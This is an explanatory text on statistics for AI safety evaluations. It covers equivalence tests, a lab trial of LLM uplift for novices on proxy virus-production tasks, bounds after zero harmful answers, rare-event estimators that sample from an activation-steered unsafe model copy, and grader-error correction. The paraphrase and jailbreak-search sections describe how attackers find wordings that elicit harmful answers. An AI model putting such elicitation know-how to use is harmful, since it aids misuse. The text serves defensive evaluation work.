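A result can be "not significant" because the difference is small or because the test is weak, as in the bleeding trial that Altman and Bland criticise. To claim that two models are about equally good, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter and requires the data to refute it. It runs as follows:

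1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Here it is 3 points.
2. Test whether A's true lead could be 3 points or more. Reject this if the observed lead plus 1.645 standard errors is below 3.
3. Test whether B's true lead could be 3 points or more. Reject this if A's observed lead minus 1.645 standard errors is above −3.
4. Declare the models equivalent only if the data reject both possibilities.

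This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% risk of a false positive, and the true difference can lie beyond only one of the two margins.

An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test answer separate questions, so all four combinations of verdicts can occur:

| Observed lead (standard error) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within 3 points? |
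|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (1.8) | −1.5 to 5.5 | −1.0 to 5.0 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5.0 (1.8) | 1.5 to 8.5 | 2.0 to 8.0 | Yes | Not shown |
| 0.5 (0.9) | −1.3 to 2.3 | −1.0 to 2.0 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1.5 (0.6) | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

A's lead over B belongs in the top row, because the evaluation is too imprecise to support either claim. The bottom row describes a difference that is real but too small to matter.

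Showing that two models are equivalent takes many questions. Even if the models are exactly equal, an evaluator has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least 2.9 standard errors. For models like A and B, that requires about 1,500 questions for a 3-point margin and about 13,700 for a 1-point margin.

Often a difference matters in only one direction. Suppose B costs half as much as A, and a buyer would accept a loss of up to 3 points. The buyer needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one. The buyer adds 1.645 standard errors to A's observed lead and accepts B if the sum is below the 3-point margin. Here the sum is 2 + 1.645 × 1.8, or about 5 points, so the buyer cannot conclude that B is good enough. B would have to tie with A or beat it on this benchmark to pass.

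Safety evaluators apply the same one-sided test to harm. To claim that a model gives novices no important help with a dangerous task, they must show that the upper bound on the increase in the novices' success is below a margin.

The margin depends on how much harm a given increase would cause, which statistics cannot determine. The people who will act on the result should choose the margin, with advice from experts on the hazard. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a wide margin, so someone outside the company should at least review the choice. The margin should be fixed before the trial begins, because it determines how many participants the trial needs and because anyone who already knows the upper bound can pick a margin just above it and declare success.

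Forecasts are one way to connect a margin to its consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. Respondents predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold increase in success, a human-caused disease outbreak would be twice as likely. A government that refused to tolerate a doubling would then need a margin well below fivefold. These predictions are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they at least let others criticize the reasoning behind a margin.

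### A laboratory trial with too few successes

The trial in that survey, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran in the summer of 2025. One of its researchers explains the motive in a note for METR (2026). OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the steps for building a virus from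 its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.76. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 LLMs did not substantially increase completion.

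Whether the interval supports that conclusion depends on the margin. In percentage points, the interval runs from a decrease of 9.9 to an increase of 6.9, so the trial rules out an increase of 10 points. It does not rule out a doubling, since doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The one-sided bound for a non-inferiority test is about 2.2, which is lower than 2.62 but still above two. The result would therefore reassure an evaluator who cares about the number of extra successes in a group like this one, but not one who cares about the proportional increase. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to show that LLMs help, so they did not need to set a margin in advance for showing that LLMs don't help.

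They had planned for far more successes. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the required size of each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) / 0.216² = 72

which is close to their own figure of 75. The experts and experienced forecasters in the companion survey also expected too much, predicting 12% and 27%.

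Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the same number of people gave much less information. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if LLMs had doubled the odds, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and the trial would have missed that effect about two times in three. The true chances of detection were probably lower still, because the normal approximation gives about 34% and 67%, and the exact test they used is less likely to detect a difference when counts are this small.

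### Finer outcomes

Completing all three tasks is a demanding measure of success, and it leaves out most of what happened in the laboratory. A participant who failed at the last step counts the same as one who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at each task separately and at the steps within it.

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The LLM group also completed this task about six days sooner.

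To combine the tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about the likely size of the effect and updates them with the data. The model lets the effect vary between tasks but pulls the separate estimates towards their average, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability, and there is an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence, since the main result concerns the whole sequence rather than a single typical task.

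The pooled estimate changes the best guess from a slight disadvantage to a modest benefit, but the interval still includes 1, so it remains uncertain whether there is a benefit.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the LLM group than in the other group reached them. If the steps were independent coin tosses, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 5 times in a million. But the steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17, and 17 is the number of steps in the three core tasks. Either count is closer to three or four pieces of evidence, one per task, than to 17 or 22, and even those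 come from the same people. A statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

A finer outcome may also measure something less relevant. One of the 22 steps was requesting the correct materials for the DNA task, and 56 people in the LLM group passed it. Researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 29 people used both suitable fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so bad advice from the LLMs may explain many failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. These counts cover only the LLM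 group, so they do not show how the difference between the groups would change.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials could find a larger benefit. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices on computer-based tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Answering questions about an experiment is a different task from carrying it out, so this doesn't contradict the laboratory result.

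### Analyses and power calculations made after the result

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the main outcome had proved uninformative. A critic can object that there are many ways to combine five tasks, and that researchers who try enough of them will eventually find one that favours LLMs. Neither a p-value nor a probability of 85.5% accounts for the analyses the researchers would have tried if this one had disappointed them.

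Several features of this trial weaken the objection. Hong and colleagues fitted four models and chose one by how well it predicted results left out of the fit, a criterion that does not favor a large effect. The other three models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The researchers had also registered some of the finer outcomes in advance, including an intermediate milestone for each task. The LLM group reached that milestone more often in every task except virus production.

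What the researchers knew when they made a choice also matters more than when they made it. After the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the yield that counted as success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure. They therefore couldn't have picked the new figure to favour one group. They chose the pooled model without this blinding. Its estimate is reasonable to use for planning the next trial and forming a provisional view, but a firm claim would need a new trial with the pooled outcome as its main test.

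Power calculated after a study has a bad reputation, which is deserved when researchers put the observed effect into the power formula. The answer then only restates the p-value. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always has a calculated power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less, so researchers could say that any study with a non-significant result had low power.

Hong and colleagues took the internet group's success rate from the data but set the effect at odds ratios of 2 and 3, regardless of the LLM group's result. Their power estimates therefore show how the unexpected difficulty of the tasks weakened the trial. The estimates are still rough, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%. Over that range, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 varies from about 20% to about 50%.

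Readers don't need a power figure to interpret this trial, because the confidence interval already shows which effects the data can rule out. The interval up to 2.62 is more informative than "36% power". The power calculation is useful for designing the next trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without LLMs, a trial needs about 315 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Making the tasks easier, or using an outcome that more people reach, would cost less than recruiting that many people.

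### Many comparisons at once

A 5% risk of a false finding applies to a single test. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes, each at the 5% level. If LLMs had no effect on any of them and the four results were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the four tests, which lowers the limit for each p-value to 0.0125. The cell culture result among regular attenders has a p-value of 0.025, so it would not be significant after this correction.

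Hong and colleagues decided not to correct for multiple comparisons because each task reflects a distinct skill. That is defensible for a reader who was interested in a particular task, such as cell culture, before seeing the results. But a reader who searches the tasks for any sign that LLMs help is using all the tests together and needs the correction.

Leaderboards make the problem much larger. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally able, we would expect about two pairs to differ significantly. The chance of at least one false difference would be about 60%. On a benchmark as noisy as the one for A and B, the best of the ten would score about 2 points above their average by luck alone. A Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons raises the critical level from 3.5 points to 5.9 and the minimum detectable effect from 5 points to 7.4. If an evaluator states in advance that they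 will only compare nine new models with one existing model, they need to correct for only nine comparisons, and the critical level is 5 points.

In safety testing, a stricter limit also means more missed hazards. Suppose evaluators check a model for 20 dangerous abilities. Instead of applying a stricter limit to all 20 tests, they can treat each significant result as provisional and repeat that test with fresh questions. An ability the model lacks would produce two significant results only 0.25% of the time, so even if the model had none of the 20 abilities, evaluators would expect only 0.05 false findings. Requiring both results also misses more real abilities, since two tests that each detect an ability 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time.

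To support a claim of safety, such as that LLMs less than double novices' success on every task, an evaluator must pass a non-inferiority test on each task. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because if LLMs really doubled success on even one task, the overall claim could pass only if that task's test wrongly passed, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a single imprecise result is enough to block the claim. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the risk ratio have upper limits of 1.6 for cell culture and 1.7 for DNA assembly, but 3.3 for virus production and 4.4 for measuring RNA. The cell culture result is also less reassuring than it looks, because 55% of the internet group succeeded at that task, and LLMs could not have doubled that rate.

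## Reading a count of zero or nearly zero

The laboratory trial produced nine successes, but many safety tests produce no events, like the 1,000 runs without a harmful answer. Such a test still provides an upper bound, the largest true rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

### The upper bound after zero events

Suppose a model answers harmfully with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n harmless runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

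(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 1,000 runs, the exact and approximate formulas both give 0.3%, the detection limit given earlier for this test.

A rate of 0.3% means 30,000 harmful answers in ten million uses. Evaluators would need three million runs without a harmful answer to bring the bound down to one in a million, or ten harmful answers in ten million uses.

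*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves this limit formally. For any scoring rule and any cap on the number of runs, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative about safety, however varied the prompts. With 1,000 runs, for example, a perfectly safe model always gets a clean result, and a model that answers harmfully once in a million runs gets one 99.9% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

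A much smaller test can be enough to show that a rate is below a loose limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) measured how often a fault-finding procedure falsely flagged sound components. It found no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The protocol's preset tolerance was 20%, so the procedure passed, but the result applies only to components like those tested.

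### Runs that repeat one another

The formula is valid only if the n runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs come from 50 scenarios with 20 repeats each, and the model behaves the same way in every repeat of a scenario. The evaluators then have only 50 independent observations, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

In practice, repeated runs of the same scenario usually agree only partly. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, and the scenarios' harm rates follow a beta distribution, the bound is about 1.7%. The evaluators can't estimate that correlation from the 1,000 runs, because the results are all zero. They have to take it from a similar test that did produce events, or use the cautious figure of 5.8%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* made the cautious choice and based its verdict on the 20 components. Counting the 54 combinations of component and operating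 condition would have lowered its bound to 5.4%.

Repeating a single prompt 1,000 times gives a bound of 0.3% for that prompt but little information about any other. The repeats also may not be fully independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated answers to a prompt as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions can correlate them, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

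Readers often can't tell which n applies. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited one zero or near-zero claim per developer. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. Readers can't use any of these numbers directly as n in the formula. The audit covers too few claims to show how common the problem is. The paper also notes that a reported "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule need not mean zero events, since 4 harmful answers in 1,000 also round to 0%.

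### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval, which assumes a normal distribution, fails when the count is zero. The standard error of an observed share p̂ is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), so when p̂ is zero the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this wrongly suggests certainty.

The formula fails because it estimates the noise from differences among the results, and here the results are all zero. Two common refinements fail for the same reason. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, so it can only draw more zeros. The correction for grouped questions multiplies deviations from the average, which are also all zero. The normal interval is still unreliable just above zero, since with one to three harmful answers in 1,000 it includes negative rates.

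Better methods exist, and they give these one-sided 95% upper bounds for 1,000 independent runs:

| Method | 0 harmful answers | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0.26% | 0.58% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.45% | 0.75% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys' prior | 0.19% | 0.39% | 0.70% |

The exact method extends the derivation above to other counts by finding the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. Wilson's method keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error at each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the count is zero.

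The Bayesian bounds depend on the prior, the distribution describing what the analyst believed about the rate before the test. With a Beta(a, b) prior, k harmful answers in n runs give an updated distribution of Beta(a + k, b + n − k) for the rate, and the upper bound is its 95th percentile. The flat prior, with a = b = 1, makes all rates between 0 and 100% equally likely. After zero events, its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact bound with one extra clean run. Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative with a = b = ½, puts more probability on rates near 0 and 100%. It gives rates below 0.1% a probability of 2%, compared with 0.1% under the flat prior, which lowers the bound after zero events from about 3/n to 1.9/n.

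Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals are wider than necessary on average. In their simulated tests with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior performed well. But their main simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one in a thousand was below 0.1%. Good average performance in that simulation is weak evidence that the intervals work well for rare harms.

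The exact bound is the better choice for a safety claim. If the true rate is 0.2%, 1,000 runs will produce no harmful answers 13.5% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound of 0.19% will then be below the true rate. The exact bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is.

Stronger priors move the bound much further. Suppose an earlier model gave no harmful answers in 9,000 runs, and an analyst counts those runs in full alongside 1,000 clean runs from the new model. The bound falls to 0.03%, but nine tenths of the evidence comes from the earlier model. Or suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero and otherwise uses a flat prior. After 1,000 clean runs, the probability of exactly zero is 99.9%, so the 95% upper bound is zero. This happens because a flat prior puts nearly all its weight on rates far above 0.3%, which 1,000 clean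 runs easily rule out. The same runs are only very weak evidence against a rate of one in a million. A Bayesian bound therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the prior.

Software can cause smaller discrepancies because standard functions return two-sided intervals, which give an exact upper limit of 0.37% for zero in 1,000. The usual two-sided Bayesian interval also leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the distribution, so with a flat prior it starts at 0.0025%. This interval would exclude zero even for a model that never shows the behaviour, so excluding zero is not evidence that the behaviour exists.

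### From three harmful answers to none

Suppose a developer finds 3 harmful answers in 1,000 runs, retrains the model and finds none in another 1,000. If retraining changed nothing, each harmful answer was equally likely to come from either version. The chance that all three came from the old version is then 1/8, and the chance that all three came from the same version, old or new, is 1/4. The drop from three to zero is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.25.

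Three harmful answers in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.06%, and a model with that rate would produce no harmful answers in 1,000 runs more than half the time. A developer might object that the chance of seeing none is only 5% at a rate of 0.3%, but that calculation treats 0.3% as the old model's true rate. A fall to zero is statistically significant only if the earlier count was at least six, and a fall from six has a p-value of 0.03. The counts would have been six and zero if the developer had run each version 2,000 times and found harmful answers at the same rates.

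### Forecasting from a risk score for each query

As in the laboratory trial, a yes-or-no result discards information about near misses. Several recent methods are designed to recover it, although *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

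log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 queries. The forecast is then that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour 1.7% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown nothing.

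They tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest.

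The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, but such a forecast would be of little use to a developer who needs to know whether a harm will occur once or a thousand times.

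To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which understates the risk because a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a keyword search on at least 100 full sampled answers per query. In that check, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would exceed an elicitation probability of 50%.

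The method also depends on a regular tail, and the line may bend beyond the range of the data. Because the line is based on only ten scores, a different test sample can give a noticeably different one. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. At a probability of one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and correct for how much likelier each answer has become:

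estimate = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version), counting harmless answers as zero

For example, suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully in 250 of 500 samples, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Each of those answers counts for 1/5,000, so together they add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 samples gives an estimated rate of harmful answers of one in 10,000 for the original model.

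The unsafe version must stay close to the original. If one of the 250 answers had a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/5,000, that answer alone would triple the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and have the original finish it. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

On the harmful requests described earlier, they compared estimates from 1,000 samples with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples, and the two generally agreed. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

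The evidence is weakest for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs on average only once in 10,000 samples, so the reference figure is very noisy. The comparison also left out every query whose reference figure was zero. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and direct sampling could not confirm those.

Importance sampling can also miss a type of harm. If the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the samples will probably contain none of it. The estimate will then be too low, and evaluators won't be able to tell from the samples. The method also needs a reliable grader and access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

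### Newer estimators and how to score them

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that does not need the unsafe copy. The researchers have the original model write many answers at once, pausing at checkpoints to sort the partial answers into groups. They duplicate answers in groups that have few, discard some from crowded groups, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They then estimate the probability of a harmful answer by adding up the weights of the answers that end up harmful. This estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but good groups make it more precise.

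Ideally, one would group partial answers by their chance of ending in harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that this is circular, because that chance at the start of the answer is the probability one wants to estimate. Liu and colleagues instead group partial answers by the model's internal activations early in the answer and by a harm score later.

They tested the method on a small story-writing model and a prompt that leads to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The results of 40 runs, each with 14,336 samples, allow a comparison with direct sampling, whose figures follow from the binomial formula:

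| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that estimated zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, best version | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

The new method needs about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. On this prompt, Angell and colleagues' method returned far fewer zeros than direct sampling but was less precise. An estimator can avoid zeros and still be wrong by a large factor. Even the best version's standard deviation is larger than the probability it estimates, so a single run gives only a rough estimate.

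Liu and colleagues emphasise that their average was within 4% of the reference figure, while the older method's was 35% away. But the older method's average over 40 runs has a standard error of 0.59 per 100,000, so its difference of 0.43 from the reference figure could easily be due to chance. The reference figure is also based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, and the new method's estimates were closer than the older method's in all three categories they report. In two of these, however, the harm rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, and 1,024 ordinary samples would have been at least as precise as the new method.

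Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when evaluators broaden their definition of harm after the test. On another prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The true rate under the new definition was 28.9 per 100,000. Their method gave 28.5, while the older method gave 12.1 because its unsafe model had been aimed at the narrower definition.

In July, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, addressed how to score such estimators. A common score uses the logarithm of the estimate, which is undefined at zero, so it can't rank a method that sometimes returns zero. They propose a penalty for reporting p when the truth is q:

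penalty = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at p = 0, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor receive about the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is almost five times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

The choice of penalties for overestimates and underestimates changes which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu compared a new estimator, which moves in small steps through the model's activations towards the rare event, with an older one that usually estimates too high. The new one did better on most comparisons when the penalties were roughly equal, but the older one did better when underestimates were penalized more. A safety evaluator may reasonably prefer the second ranking, though overestimates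 also do harm if they cause a developer to withhold a safe model.

This comparison used models with one to four layers, random token sequences as input, and the model's single next token as the event. For probabilities of one in a billion, the reference figures came from about four events in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

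### When users ask different questions

A zero count, or a forecast from it, applies to deployment only if deployment queries resemble the test queries. Suppose all 1,000 clean runs were in English, but 5% of users write in other languages. The rate for that 5% is untested and could be as high as 100%, so the only guaranteed bound on the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.3%. If the evaluators move 100 of the runs to the other languages and still find nothing, the bound falls to about 0.32%. Covering a neglected group can therefore lower the bound far more than adding runs of the usual kind.

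Extrapolation can't account for a type of query that is missing from the test. If one deployment query in 10,000 belongs to a type that produces harm half the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then come only from other queries, and the forecast could be close to zero, although 100,000 deployment queries would produce about five harmful answers from this type alone. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on deployment queries that differed from the test queries in this way. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta release, which helps only while users keep asking similar things.

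Small changes in wording can matter as much as a new type of query. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the request.

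They then used 30% of the paraphrased queries to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they describe splitting the whole set at random, so almost every request would have had paraphrases in both parts. The test is therefore better evidence for predictions about new wordings of the same requests than for predictions about new requests.

People who want a harmful answer will try different wordings until one works. If one paraphrase in 500 succeeds, a test with one random paraphrase in each of 1,000 runs would produce no successes 13.5% of the time. Someone who tries 1,000 paraphrases has an 86% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it or share it. Once that happens, the average success rate over random wordings no longer describes the risk, so evaluators also need to estimate how hard it is to find a wording that works.

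## Correcting for the grader's own errors

The bounds for zero and near-zero counts assume that the grader labels every answer correctly. The grader is usually another language model, which reads a transcript (the record of a run) and flags it if the behaviour being tested for seems present. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a transcript that contains the behaviour, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't flag a clean one. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 misses one in ten transcripts that contain the behaviour and wrongly flags one in a hundred clean ones.

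When harm is rare, false flags matter much more than misses because nearly all transcripts are clean. This grader flags about 10 in every 1,000 transcripts from a model that never misbehaves, so evaluators can expect a flagged rate of at least 1% from any model. The count also varies by chance, and a harmless model would get 12 or more flags about 30% of the time. The critical level is therefore 15 flags, and the detection limit is a true rate of about 1.5%, five times the limit for an error-free grader.

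### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Some flags fall on harmful transcripts and the rest on clean ones, so on average

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

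true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false flags. The denominator is how much the flagged rate rises when the true rate goes from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the grader flags 12 of 1,000 transcripts, or 1.2%. The corrected rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.89, or 0.22%, less than a fifth of the flagged rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw grader scores are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this grader, the bias changes direction at a true rate of 9%.

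If the grader flags 8 transcripts instead, the corrected rate is −0.22%. A true rate can't be negative; the estimate falls below zero because the grader raised fewer flags than the 10 expected from false positives alone. Chance could explain this with 1,000 transcripts, since a harmless model would get 8 or fewer flags about a third of the time. But 400 flags in 50,000 transcripts, also a rate of 0.8%, would be too few to attribute to chance, so the grader's specificity on those transcripts must be higher than the assumed 99%.

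Currie's advice to publish the estimate itself also applies to negative estimates. If evaluators tested many harmless models on 1,000 transcripts each and replaced every negative estimate with zero, their results would average about 0.14% instead of zero.

### When the specificity is itself an estimate

So far the specificity has been a known number. In practice, evaluators estimate it by running the grader on transcripts that people have already judged to be clean. Suppose the 99% comes from 2 false flags on 200 clean transcripts. An exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate then runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, and the corrected rates vary with it:

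| False-positive rate | Corrected rate if the grader flags 1.2% | Corrected rate if it flags 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.22% | −0.22% |
| 3.6% | −2.8% | −3.2% |

Both results are compatible with a true rate of zero, and also with a rate several times larger than 0.22%. The table still leaves out the luck of which 1,000 transcripts the grader read. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one formula:

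standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the flagged rate among n transcripts and θ is the corrected rate. Sp is the specificity, measured on m₀ clean transcripts, and Se is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ harmful ones. If the sensitivity of 0.90 was measured on 100 harmful transcripts, the corrected rate of 0.22% for 12 flags has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points, four times the estimate. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small counts, the 95% interval is 0 to 1.9% for 12 flags and 0 to 1.4% for 8.

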